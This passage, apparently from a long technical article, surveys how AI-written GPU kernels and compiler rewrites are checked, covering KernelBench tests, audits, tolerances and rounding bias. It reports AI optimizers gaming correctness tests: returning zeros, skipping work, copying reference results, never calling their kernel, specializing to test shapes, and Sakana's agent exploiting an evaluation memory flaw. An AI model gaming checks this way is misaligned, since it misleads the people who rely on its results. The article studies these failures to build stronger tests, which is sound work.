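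The 90% figure would probably be lower on ordinary code, because the researchers chose short functions for which Alive2 had already proved LLVM's own optimization correct. This excludes functions that are hard to check. They also found a couple of cases in which Alive2 gave the wrong verdict, probably because of loops. A model trained against a checker could learn to exploit such mistakes. There was little sign of that here, since neither "instcombine" nor the reward encouraged changes to loops.

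The CoV framework, also from 2026, deals with rewrites that Alive2 can neither prove nor refute. It first discards AI-vectorized loops that have syntax errors or fail a checksum test, then passes the rest to Alive2. For loops that remain undecided, it adds checks that run with the program, in batches and in parallel to save time. On a benchmark of 151 loops, CoV increased vectorization coverage by 13.9% over LLVM and 10.6% over GCC. A runtime check covers only the inputs the program receives, and it slows every run somewhat.

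Other AI optimizers rely on tests alone. In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026) use language models to rewrite a program as C, LLVM's intermediate language and assembly code, while another model writes the tests that check the results. The optimized programs ran 1.25 times as fast on average as those from LLVM's C compiler at a high optimization setting.

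### A language model in place of the compiler

In *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra translates a kernel's Triton code directly into PTX, skipping the Triton compiler's intermediate languages, and then revises the PTX using test results and speed measurements. Each translation is for one GPU model and one set of array sizes. Across 22 kernels, the translated kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the Triton compiler's output.

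The researchers define a translation as correct if its output stays within a tolerance of the original's for every permitted input. In practice, they accepted a translation if it passed safety checks and stayed within tolerance on random inputs chosen to provoke overflow, underflow, cancellation and loss of precision. They also tried to mislead the model with a matrix multiplication that subtracted where it should add, and with a kernel whose name referred to one function and whose comments described another, but the model followed the code each time.

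The system can also require a proof from Volta, a checker for PTX that treats numbers as exact. When Volta rejected an instruction it didn't support, the model had to write the kernel another way. The table gives speeds on Nvidia's B200 chip relative to the Triton compiler.

| Kernel | Tests only | Tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (replaces negative numbers with zero) | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Matrix-vector multiplication | 1.15× | 1.15× |
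| Convolution | 1.35× | 0.77× |
| FlashAttention | 1.37× | 0.78× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 0.24× |

Matrix multiplication lost the most because Volta did not yet support the B200's fastest instructions for it. Costa and colleagues therefore extended Volta to cover them, which increased its trusted base from 42,000 to 60,000 lines of code. They do not claim the extended version is sound, so it might accept a wrong kernel. The extended version verified the unrestricted versions of ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten taken from recent research papers.

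The kernels that Volta could not verify include the three research kernels with the largest speedups (3.34, 2.51 and 1.55 times). The one with the largest speedup multiplies by weights that are all +1 or −1, and the model's version builds those weights by setting the sign bit of a stored number. Volta treats values as exact numbers, which have no bits, so it cannot handle this kind of step. The evidence for that kernel is that it passed the random tests.

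## Accepting kernels by test: the AI CUDA Engineer and an audit of 2,638 kernels

For most AI-written kernels, the only evidence of correctness is that they passed a test on random inputs. The usual test comes from KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark in which a language model replaces PyTorch code with faster GPU code. Researchers use the test results to rank models and as a reward when they train models to write kernels. A gap in the test can therefore make rankings inaccurate, and training can teach a model to exploit it.

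### How KernelBench accepts a kernel

KernelBench has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 whole models. Each problem supplies a PyTorch reference and a function that generates random inputs of one fixed shape. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the benchmark runs the new code on such inputs, checks that the outputs match the reference's, and compares the running times. The outputs match if they satisfy the *allclose* formula on five inputs. Both atol and rtol were originally 10⁻². *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the newer values as 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit ones.

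The generators typically draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so a kernel that leaves it out passes no matter how many inputs the tester draws. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples: relu(x − 2), which is zero for every input between 0 and 1, and the mean of a softmax, which is the same constant for any input.

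The tolerance can also be larger than the correct outputs. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that applies softmax to 393,216 numbers at a time. The outputs average 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes with a tolerance of 10⁻². It would also pass at 10⁻⁴, because no output can exceed 7 × 10⁻⁶ when the inputs are between 0 and 1.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that the operations in three other problems cancel out algebraically, so the right answer is zero for every input. A kernel that skips the work and returns zeros is correct on these problems and can show a speedup of 30 to 200 times.

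The Scaling Intelligence Lab has since revised the problems and the tests. Its post on the new version, *KernelBench v0.1*, lists common ways models cheat, such as writing a CUDA kernel and never calling it, and explains how to judge whether a reported speedup is plausible. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* describes an agent that passed the correctness test on all 250 problems, so passing it no longer distinguishes strong systems.

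### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that translated PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and evolved faster versions. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch and released an archive of more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its tests. Within about a day, people who ran the code found that some speedups were false. One kernel with a reported speedup of about 150 times was three times slower than PyTorch.

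Sakana conceded that its system had found other loopholes in addition to a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company said it would revise its paper.

The test did not establish that a kernel had computed its answer itself. Zhu and colleagues list a related weakness in KernelBench, which ran the reference first and left its results where the tested program could access them. A tighter tolerance would not catch a copied answer, which matches the reference exactly.

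Later in 2025 the Sakana team published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the test conditions more and uses language models to look for incorrect kernels. Shah and Shrestha (2026) object in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that a language model's verdict has its own error rate, which someone has to measure.

Later studies disagree about how many kernels in Sakana's archive are wrong. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 that the archive marked as correct and found only one with wrong values on varied inputs, although 37 failed on a new shape. *KernelAudit* found wrong behavior in 35 of 229. In *KernelMutate* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues reran 227 kernels on five random inputs each, and 95 failed. The studies used different samples and different definitions of a wrong kernel. *KernelMutate* also counts kernels that fail to load or change their own inputs.

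*KernelAudit* remeasured 68 of the archive's kernels that had stable timings and found a median speedup of 1.05 times, compared with a median claimed speedup of 1.14 times.

### The audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha's main audit covers a public dataset from Dr. Kernel, a project that trains language models to write kernels. The dataset has 8,920 examples for fine-tuning, each ending in a Triton kernel that replaces a PyTorch module. A model trained on these examples may also learn the kernels' defects.

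The auditors started with the 3,134 kernels for matrix multiplication, attention, softmax, running totals, normalization, convolution and reductions (such as sums and maxima). They first kept only the 2,970 with a recorded speedup, which they used as a proxy for acceptance because the dataset does not directly record whether a kernel passed a correctness test. Of these, they kept the 2,919 whose reference takes a floating-point input that the audit could vary. Finally, they dropped 281 kernels whose failures came from the compiler or the test setup, leaving 2,638.

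They then checked twelve properties against the PyTorch module, run in 32-bit arithmetic. They derived any tolerance a check needed from how rounding errors build up in a sum. Each percentage below is a share of the kernels to which that check applied. Subnormals are numbers so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer digits.

| Property | Kernels that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities appear where the reference has them | 868 | 34.2% |
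| Right values on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Works for other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps a 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Regrouped sums stay within a rounding bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| Right values in 32-bit and two 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treats subnormals as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Right values on sums built to expose a bad order | 136 | 5.3% |
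| Same bits on five repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output stays on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Right gradients | not applicable | – |
| Fits the chip's registers and memory | not applicable | – |

The last two checks did not apply because the kernels compute no gradients and the dataset has no compiled-resource data.

Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% had at least one violation. In 39.5% (1,043 kernels), the auditors found a problem that would be a failure at any tolerance, such as replacing a NaN with a number, giving different results on repeated runs, or crashing. The auditors left subnormals out of the 39.5% figure because many production kernels deliberately round them to zero.

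One of the 1,043 kernels is a matrix multiplication that returned the same block of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the previous one. The dataset lists a fourfold speedup for it, which Shah and Shrestha attribute to the reused memory. A test that checks one result at a time would miss the defect.

### Do swallowed NaNs count as errors?

The 39.5% figure depends mostly on one check. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 returned a finite number, or an infinity of the wrong sign, where the reference returned a non-finite value. Without that check, the figure drops to 8.7% (229 kernels), and the broader 62.1% figure drops to 42.9%.

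A kernel can replace a NaN with a number by accident. ReLU returns the larger of x and 0, and the usual maximum function in CUDA, given a NaN and a number, returns the number. A ReLU kernel that uses this function turns NaN into 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

The audit provoked these failures by putting NaNs and infinities in the input. A kernel's author could fairly object that nobody promised to handle such inputs, which usually mean something has already gone wrong. Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. If the module passes a NaN on and the kernel doesn't, the behavior has changed, even if someone prefers the new behavior.

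They also argue from their experience training a model with 1.1 billion parameters, when a NaN near step 250 led them to find a mistake in their code. A kernel that turned NaNs into numbers could have hidden the mistake, and training would have continued on corrupted data.

The reply is convincing for kernels that will run in training, where a NaN warns that something has gone wrong. It is weaker for a kernel documented as accepting only finite inputs, since equivalence only concerns permitted inputs. In either case, the 23.6% of kernels that failed on varied inputs is closer than the 39.5% to the share that give wrong answers in ordinary use, although this check also includes extreme values, such as inputs around a million.

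Another objection is that the audit is too strict. KernelBench's original test accepts 2,472 of the 2,638 kernels, and the audit rejects 1,487 of those. Only 14 kernels pass the audit and fail KernelBench's test. A stricter checker would produce almost exactly this pattern, because it would reject extra kernels and accept no extra ones. The imbalance therefore does not prove that KernelBench's test has a blind spot. Shah and Shrestha argue that it does, because they expect a merely stricter checker to disagree in both directions.

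The auditors' other evidence is better. With KernelBench's tolerance tightened to 10⁻⁴, 1,263 kernels still pass it and fail the audit, so most of the gap comes from properties that KernelBench doesn't test. The auditors also traced 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 plainly broken and 8 wrong only under a tight enough tolerance, and set aside 7 as outside the audit's scope. Seven of their own kernels also passed every applicable check, after one check had exposed a missing size test in one of them.

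### Harder tests

Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, made two main changes to KernelBench. They added hidden tests that multiply the usual inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1, with a tolerance of 10⁻³. They also enabled TF32 in PyTorch, a faster and less precise mode for matrix multiplication on recent Nvidia chips, because engineers commonly turn it on. GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models tested, but its average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, meaning its kernels were slower on average.

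Most of that drop came from the fairer speed comparison. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations. In 26 of those 100 problems, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the usual test but failed a hidden one. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the benchmark's shape. It passed the usual test with a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the study, but failed when the inputs were negative.

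The hidden tests keep the original shapes because Zhang and colleagues regard specializing code to one shape as legitimate optimization, whereas Shah and Shrestha count failure on a new shape as a violation. The teams disagree about which inputs are permitted, and the question remains open when a benchmark doesn't specify them.

Du and colleagues measured how much such changes help. They inserted 10,303 small faults into correct CUDA kernels for 188 problems, then kept the 7,384 they could expose with a valid input. KernelBench's original test missed 16.9% of these. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but 27.8% of synchronization faults and 78.6% of precision faults. It failed to catch 58 of 198 missing barriers.

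On a slightly larger pool of faults, the hidden inputs of *KernelBench-Verified* raised the share caught by 4.0 percentage points, and its tighter tolerance added another 4.5. Choosing inputs for each problem worked better. With one ordinary random input and one aimed at likely faults, the researchers caught 98.0% of the 7,384 faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random inputs. When they chose the inputs using only half of the faults, two inputs still caught 94.8% of the other half.

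More extreme inputs help only up to a point, because rounding can make two correct kernels disagree on very large numbers. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method that draws inputs of widely varying size, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Setting a tolerance that distinguishes rounding from error is a separate problem.

Testing with more random inputs of the same kind rejects almost no additional kernels. In *KernelMutate*, a test with five random inputs rejected 177 of 838 released CUDA kernels, and a test with 32 rejected 179. The five-input test accepted 548 kernels, but a broader set of tests, with extreme values and other number formats, found failures in 498 of them.

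That 91% share overstates the problem. Of the 498 kernels, 362 failed only on 16-bit numbers, nearly always because they would not run, and most of their publishers never promised 16-bit support. The other 136, a quarter of the accepted kernels, failed on 32-bit numbers. Some of these 32-bit failures may be false alarms, because the most thorough test suite also flagged 7 of 16 kernels that outside researchers had labeled correct.

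*KernelAudit* compares six automatic acceptance tests on 716 kernels, 60 of which are controls built to break the rules. Depending on the test, between 51.7% and 66.9% of the accepted kernels failed the audit, excluding those for which the audit was inconclusive. Most failed because they called an existing library routine for the main computation instead of implementing it. To detect this, the audit replaces the routine's result with noise and checks whether the kernel's output changes.

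A kernel that calls a library can defeat the purpose of a benchmark and still produce the right answer. In the two main collections of CUDA kernels, the audit found evidence of wrong outputs in only 4.0% to 10.1% of the kernels that the tests accepted. The researchers also added the ban on library routines themselves, as the original instructions to the models had no general ban. Human reviewers, who allowed library calls that the task had declared, estimated an overall failure rate of 44.2% to 51.6% in these collections, compared with the audit's 56.1% to 70.8%.

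Of the six in the comparison, robust-kbench has the tightest tolerance, 10⁻⁵. Among the kernels it accepted from the main collections, the audit was conclusive for 277, and 193 of those failed. Tight tolerances do not expose library calls, because the library's answer is usually very accurate.

### When the kernel's author optimizes for the test

Du and colleagues planted their faults by fixed rules, regardless of whether a test would catch them. An AI optimizer keeps the fastest version that passes the test. Skipping part of the work makes a kernel faster, so the optimizer's search favors faults that the test misses.

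Suppose a kernel gives a wrong result on a share p of random inputs. The probability that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A kernel that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes five tests 59% of the time and 32 tests only 3% of the time. But if a search produces 100 independent kernels like this, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes all 32. Testing each kernel on a thousand fresh inputs would almost certainly detect all 100, but more inputs from the same generator would never detect a kernel that fails only on inputs the generator doesn't produce, as with the missing ReLU.

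Hidden tests make it harder to target such a gap, but some shortcuts still pass them. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both changes. Both reviewers flagged the same six kernels, and a manual check confirmed that four were cheating. That count would exclude any shortcut that only one reviewer, or neither, noticed. The researchers removed the four by having the models write those kernels again without seeing the test inputs or their sizes.

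They warn that a model could anticipate a fixed set of transformations. A model that learns which hidden test it failed could also change the kernel to pass that test without fixing the underlying bug. They suggest having a language model read each kernel and write new tests aimed at its likely weaknesses.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a self-improving system that retests its leading kernels during the search. When a kernel becomes the fastest of a run, the system usually reruns it on sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme inputs. By November 11, 2026, 95.9% of the leading kernels it had checked passed and 1.8% failed. The search stops treating a kernel as the best if it fails. However, the system also reports the failure to the controller that directs the search, which gives the optimizer some information about the hidden test.

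A stricter test also accepts fewer kernels. Li and colleagues used *KernelAudit* to choose one kernel for each of 232 tasks, or none if no kernel qualified. It chose kernels for 62 tasks (27%). Human reviewers judged one of those kernels unsafe and had not reviewed another. The six existing tests chose kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, and reviewers judged 15% to 41% of those kernels unsafe. The unsafe label includes kernels that make undeclared library calls.

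A failed test can prove a kernel wrong if the input is permitted and the tolerance is sound. A pass covers only the inputs and properties tested, and it is weaker evidence when the kernel's author has searched for ways to pass. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can prove that a test misses particular faults but cannot certify that a passing kernel is correct.

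## Choosing a tolerance: 2,739 kernel replacements in real models

A kernel that returns only zeros passes KernelBench's softmax problem because every correct output is smaller than the tolerance. The same weakness hides less obvious bugs. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) tried several buggy kernels on this problem with the newer tolerance of 10⁻⁴. KernelBench accepted one with a data race from a missing barrier, one that skipped half the output positions, and one that stored every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, where the outputs are larger, the kernel that skipped positions was off by up to 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and the shifted one by up to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴.

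Racecheck, Nvidia's tool for detecting data races, did flag the kernel with the missing barrier. But it checks only the memory that threads in a block share. It also reported races in some of Nvidia's own fast matrix multiplications, though Martínez and Sorensen suspect those reports were false alarms.

One remedy is to make the test scale-invariant, so that multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the verdict. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, propose such checks after finding that one of their own kernels had scored a 283-fold speedup while writing only 0.3% of its output. *ForgeKernel* (2026), which describes a system that evolves kernels, combines two checks for some kernels with small outputs: a tolerance that scales with the outputs, and a bound on the cosine between the output and the reference.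 The cosine equals 1 whenever the two lists of numbers are proportional, so on its own it would not detect an error that doubled every output.

### Correct kernels that fail

Martínez and Sorensen also submitted a textbook matrix multiplication as the solution to a matrix-vector problem. Each output is a sum of 2²⁰ (about a million) products, which the kernel adds from left to right. KernelBench rejected the kernel because its output differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5.

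That sounds like a serious error, but the correct answers are large too. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, as they usually are in KernelBench, the products average a quarter and the sums are near 262,000. The tolerance then permits a difference of about 26, and 53.5 is an error of 0.02%. (Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as "of order one", which is hard to square with a sum of a million such products.)

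The researchers then switched to Kahan summation, which tracks the digits lost in each addition and adds them back. The largest difference fell to about 0.03, roughly the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers at that size, so PyTorch's answer was probably more accurate than the textbook kernel's. The textbook kernel was still a correct program for multiplying matrices, but it added the numbers in a poor order.

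Five Triton matrix multiplications failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but passed at 10⁻³ because Triton, by default, multiplies 32-bit numbers in TF32 on recent Nvidia chips. TF32 keeps 10 binary digits after the leading 1 instead of 23. All five passed at 10⁻⁴ once the researchers set Triton to use full precision, which makes the multiplication much slower. The benchmark's problem descriptions don't state the required precision, so the choice of tolerance determines whether the TF32 versions are acceptable.

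To address these issues, Martínez and Sorensen used AI agents to write kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation problems in Kuiper, a framework in which a kernel's source code carries a machine-checked proof. For 14 problems, mostly simple ones like ReLU, the theorem guarantees the exact floating-point result. For the other 86, it guarantees only that the output approximates the result in real arithmetic, with no bound on the error. The left-to-right sum and the Kahan sum satisfy the same theorem, although KernelBench accepts only the Kahan sum. Anyone who needs to limit the error still has to choose a tolerance.

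### A fixed number

Most developers choose tolerances by hand. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) collects examples from widely used kernel libraries. A test in vLLM, a system for running language models, set both atol and rtol to 0.5, so for a reference value of 1 it accepted anything from 0 to 2. The kernel it tested used a wrong memory offset and corrupted its output for some sequences. The test missed this partly because of the loose tolerance and partly because it compared only a small part of the output. Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, has a test with an atol of 10,000.

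Tolerances also tend to grow. Shi searched the histories of 11 libraries for tolerance changes and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One would expect this if developers mostly respond to the failures they see, because a tolerance that is too tight raises false alarms that someone has to deal with, while the errors missed by a loose one go unnoticed.

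No single tolerance is right for all inputs. RMSNorm, a step in most current language models, divides each row of numbers by the square root of their mean square. If the numbers in a row are tiny, the division magnifies every rounding error. Shi tested correct versions of the kernel that computes RMSNorm's gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit number but only 8 significant binary digits. With atol and rtol both set to 0.00625, all of them passed on inputs drawn from a bell curve. On rows of tiny numbers, they needed 0.125, 20 times as much.

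The reference can also be inaccurate. For one of these gradients, the exact value was about 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, while PyTorch's BF16 version returned 0.0018158, an error of 24%. A test against PyTorch in BF16 therefore rejects the kernel even though its result is more accurate. In Shi's study, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of the runs of correct Liger kernels, often because the reference was inaccurate.

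### A threshold fitted to correct runs

A tester can instead measure the errors of a correct kernel and set the tolerance just above them. Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) finds that the usual tolerances are 10 to 1,000 times larger than those errors, so they can be much tighter. Shah and Shrestha, who audited the 2,638 accepted kernels, describe Sarkar's method for tightening them. For each operation and number format, the tester records the errors of correct runs and sets the tolerance to 1.5 times their 95th percentile.

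The fitted tolerances caught 2,034 of 2,467 runs of buggy kernels (82.4%), up from 1,805 (73.2%) with the hand-picked ones. They also rejected 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels, while the hand-picked ones rejected none. Shah and Shrestha add that the method needs a set of runs already known to be correct, which may not exist for a new operation.

Shi's results for the same rule are much worse. Tolerances fitted on earlier runs rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs, depending on the library, and at least 90% on rows of tiny numbers. Variants of the rule did little better, including some that measured errors against a 64-bit reference. Shi's later runs included shapes and input distributions that the fitting had not covered, which probably explains the gap between the two studies. *V-ABFT* (2026), a paper on detecting hardware faults during matrix multiplication, also criticizes fitted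 thresholds for failing to carry over to other data.

### A threshold derived from rounding theory

Shah and Shrestha derive their tolerance for regrouped sums from the arithmetic itself:

tolerance ≈ 4 × ε × √N × scale.

Here N is the number of terms, ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format, and the scale reflects the size of the numbers involved. In 32-bit arithmetic ε is 2⁻²³, so for N = 4,096 the tolerance is

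4 × 2⁻²³ × 64 × scale = 2⁻¹⁵ × scale ≈ 0.00003 × scale.

At a scale of 1, a fixed tolerance of 0.01 is about 330 times as large as the scaled tolerance. The two are equal at a scale of about 330. Above that, the fixed tolerance is stricter and starts to reject legitimate rounding.

The square root comes from treating rounding errors as random. If 4,096 errors of equal size all had the same sign, they would add up to 4,096 times one error, but if each is equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 64 times one error. A worst-case bound has to grow with N and is usually far too loose. *V-ABFT* puts such bounds for matrix multiplication at 10,000 to 100,000 times the actual errors, and a check that uses them misses most of the faults it could have detected.

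But the errors must average out to zero. Shi tested this on tensor cores, the matrix multiplication units on Nvidia's chips, by having them add up positive products. On both GPUs tested, the sums tended to be too small. The measurements fit hardware that cuts off excess digits at regular intervals (every 16 products on one chip, every 8 on the other) instead of rounding to the nearest number.

Shi's tool, numoracle, extends the derived approach to whole kernels and gives every output its own tolerance, so a row of tiny numbers gets a wider tolerance than an ordinary row. The tester writes a short reference program that also specifies where the kernel rounds and to which format. The tool runs this program in 64-bit arithmetic on the same input as the kernel and tracks an error bound for each value. The bound allows for sums in any order and includes the measured bias of the tensor cores.

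Shi planted faults in 13 operations from Liger-Kernel, vLLM and Unsloth, and kept the 124 faults that changed the output. In the results below, a test counts as catching a fault only if it rejects the faulty kernel and accepts the correct one on the same input.

| Test | Correct runs rejected, of 3,600 | Faults caught, of 124 |
|---|---|---|
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 208 (5.8%) | 76 |
| AMD's proposed formula, based on number formats and the length of the sum | 646 (17.9%) | 83 |
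| PyTorch's default tolerances | 1,210 (33.6%) | 59 |
| numoracle | 0 | 116 |

AMD's formula also derives its tolerance, but it sets a single absolute value for the whole output from the largest value in the reference, which doesn't seem to be enough. Shi also tuned 400 combinations of fixed tolerances for the Liger kernels. Of those that kept false alarms to 1% in every group of inputs, none caught more than 31 of the 53 planted faults, while numoracle caught 50.

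The better test takes more work to set up and longer to run. References for the Liger kernels take 10 to 29 lines each, and their rounding steps have to be right. Checking the outputs typically takes milliseconds, about 80 times as long as running the kernel. On some inputs with very large or widely spread values, the tool could not rule out an overflow, and its result was inconclusive.

Its low false-alarm rate also depends on the assumption that ordinary rounding errors average out to zero. Shi offers a mode without this assumption. In that mode, the bounds for some low-precision matrix multiplications are 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide, and the tool no longer detects some instances of a real bug.

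### What accepted differences do to a model

All these methods set a limit on how far a kernel's output may differ from the correct values. Whether a given error matters depends on the model around the kernel. Wang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) by putting 1,160 published kernels into 13 real models at three levels of numerical precision and comparing each model's answers before and after. The kernels came from the KernelBench leaderboard and from CUDA-L1, a project that trains a language model to write kernels.

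In 55.28% of the 2,739 replacements, at least one of the model's outputs changed. Most of these changes hardly affected accuracy, but in 11 cases (0.4%) accuracy dropped by more than 50%. It is unclear from the abstract whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score, but the worst drop exceeds 50% by either measure. Gemma-4-E4B, one of Google's open-weight models, fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing recognizable answers.

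The 55% figure is weak evidence of bugs, because a language model picks its next word from a list of scores, and when two scores are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change the choice. Even legitimate regrouping can change it. The 11 collapses are more worrying. They might come from real bugs that a loose test missed, such as the shifted softmax, or from small errors that the model amplified. It is impossible to tell which from the replacements alone, because a published kernel may differ from the reference in many ways at once.

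Wang and colleagues therefore ran 6,928 more evaluations in which they added errors of a controlled size at chosen places in the model. The effect depended on the precision, the operation and the set of questions. In Gemma-4-12B, run in a 16-bit format, errors added to the normalization step after attention changed the output for 73.6% of MMLU questions, but errors of the same size in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible word, changed none.

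The kernel's position in the model may explain this. An error in the final layer can only shift the scores slightly, so the answer stays the same unless the top two scores were almost equal. An error after attention passes through every later layer, and each one can amplify it. A tolerance that is safe for a kernel in one position may therefore be too loose for the same kernel in another.

Testers could measure the model's accuracy instead of comparing outputs numerically, but they would need many questions. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes approximate kernels for a model that runs the same layers several times. The kernels would ship only if accuracy on 87 school math problems fell by no more than one percentage point. Each problem is worth 1.15 points, so a net loss of one correct answer would exceed the limit. The model solved 64 problems with the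 exact kernels and 62 with one set of approximate kernels.

The drop of 2.3 points had a standard error of 1.62 points, so it could easily have been chance. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the difference was 0.15 points, well within the limit, but the standard error was still 0.55 points, so a real loss of half a point could have gone unnoticed. The team left the kernels out anyway because they were not faster.

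*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that move software from Nvidia's chips to Google's, concludes that no universal tolerance can reliably separate rounding differences from defects. It uses numerical thresholds only to decide when to investigate further and leaves the acceptance limit to the program's users.

### Small errors that all point the same way

Errors have more time to do damage in training than in answering questions, because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced the cause of a failure that had puzzled users for over two years. When people trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with FlashAttention in BF16, training went well for several thousand steps before the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, shot up.

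Qiu and Yao recorded the training data from a failed run and replayed it in the same order while changing one part of the computation at a time. Turning off FlashAttention's division of the work into pieces made no difference. Using standard attention in the second layer alone prevented the failure. Computing just one product in that layer, the weighted sum that forms the output of attention, in 32-bit arithmetic also prevented it.

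The errors begin with the rounding of this sum. FlashAttention subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, so the largest score gets a weight of exactly 1. If two scores tie for largest, two values enter the sum at full size. In the part of the output where the errors arose, these values were mostly negative. The GPU computes the sum in 32 bits and then rounds it to BF16.

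BF16 numbers with magnitudes between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, and those with magnitudes between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart. Two negative numbers from the lower range can add up to a total in the higher one, and that total is either a BF16 number or exactly halfway between two of them. Halfway cases normally round up about as often as down, so their rounding errors cancel out. But the sum also includes many tiny negative terms from other words in the text, which push each halfway case just below the middle.

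In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is about −4.70399. The two nearest BF16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, and their midpoint is −4.703125, so the sum rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the two large values add up to a BF16 number, rounding removes the tiny terms and leaves only a small positive error. The large errors are all negative, so the output is too low on average.

The bias reaches the weights through the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each weight should change. For each word, FlashAttention multiplies the output of attention by the gradient of that output, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Qiu and Yao call the result δ. Where the output was too low, the gradient tended to be negative as well, so δ came out too high. The resulting error in the weight update is approximately

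(sum of the errors in δ) × R,

up to a constant factor, where R is a matrix that stayed nearly the same from word to word and from step to step. In the 100 or so steps around the failure, the errors in δ added up to a steadily growing positive total. They kept pushing the weights in the same direction until training broke down.

A tolerance would not have caught this. The error in the example is about 0.3% of the value, and KernelBench's tolerance for 16-bit numbers would permit almost four times as much. A tighter tolerance would not help, because −4.71875 is the closest BF16 number to the exact sum, so any test that rejects it would also reject a correctly rounded result.

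A bound on the size of an error ignores its sign, which matters more than size over many steps. Suppose rounding shifts a weight by an amount e at each of 10,000 steps. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is around 100e. If the signs are all the same, the total is 10,000e. A test that checks the error size in one kernel call gives the same result in both cases. Real training is more complicated, because later steps can correct or amplify earlier errors, but the example shows how much cancellation normally reduces the total error. Proved error bounds, such as those in TensorLean, a project that verifies production kernels in Lean, also ignore sign. The derived tolerance with √N goes further and assumes that errors cancel.

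Qiu and Yao's fix changes only the number that FlashAttention subtracts. When several scores tie for the largest, it subtracts a number larger than those scores, so that no weight is exactly 1. With the fix, the small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion under each of two optimizers, and a medium-sized one trained for 100,000. A checker that treats numbers as exact would accept the old and new versions as equivalent, though only the new one trains reliably in BF16.

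The evidence comes from GPT-2, and Qiu and Yao say that larger models, other designs and 8-bit formats need separate study. They saw consistent results on two Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei processor, so the rounding effect is not specific to one chip.

A test for bias would have to keep the sign of each error. If 10,000 outputs have independent errors of typical size e that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the average error should be about e/100 in size. An average of e/10 would be strong evidence of bias, even if every error was within tolerance. The test would also need realistic inputs, because the bias in FlashAttention depended on tied scores and mostly negative values, which arose during training and would be rare in random test data.

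Some teams already go beyond comparing outputs on random numbers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers test new kernels against a PyTorch reference, using shapes from their own models and several input distributions, including some with outliers. They compare gradients as well as outputs, and they treat a new kernel like any other change to how the model learns.

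## Batch-invariant kernels and results that differ from run to run

Testing against a reference is simplest when the reference always gives the same answer. A language model on a busy server often doesn't, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times.

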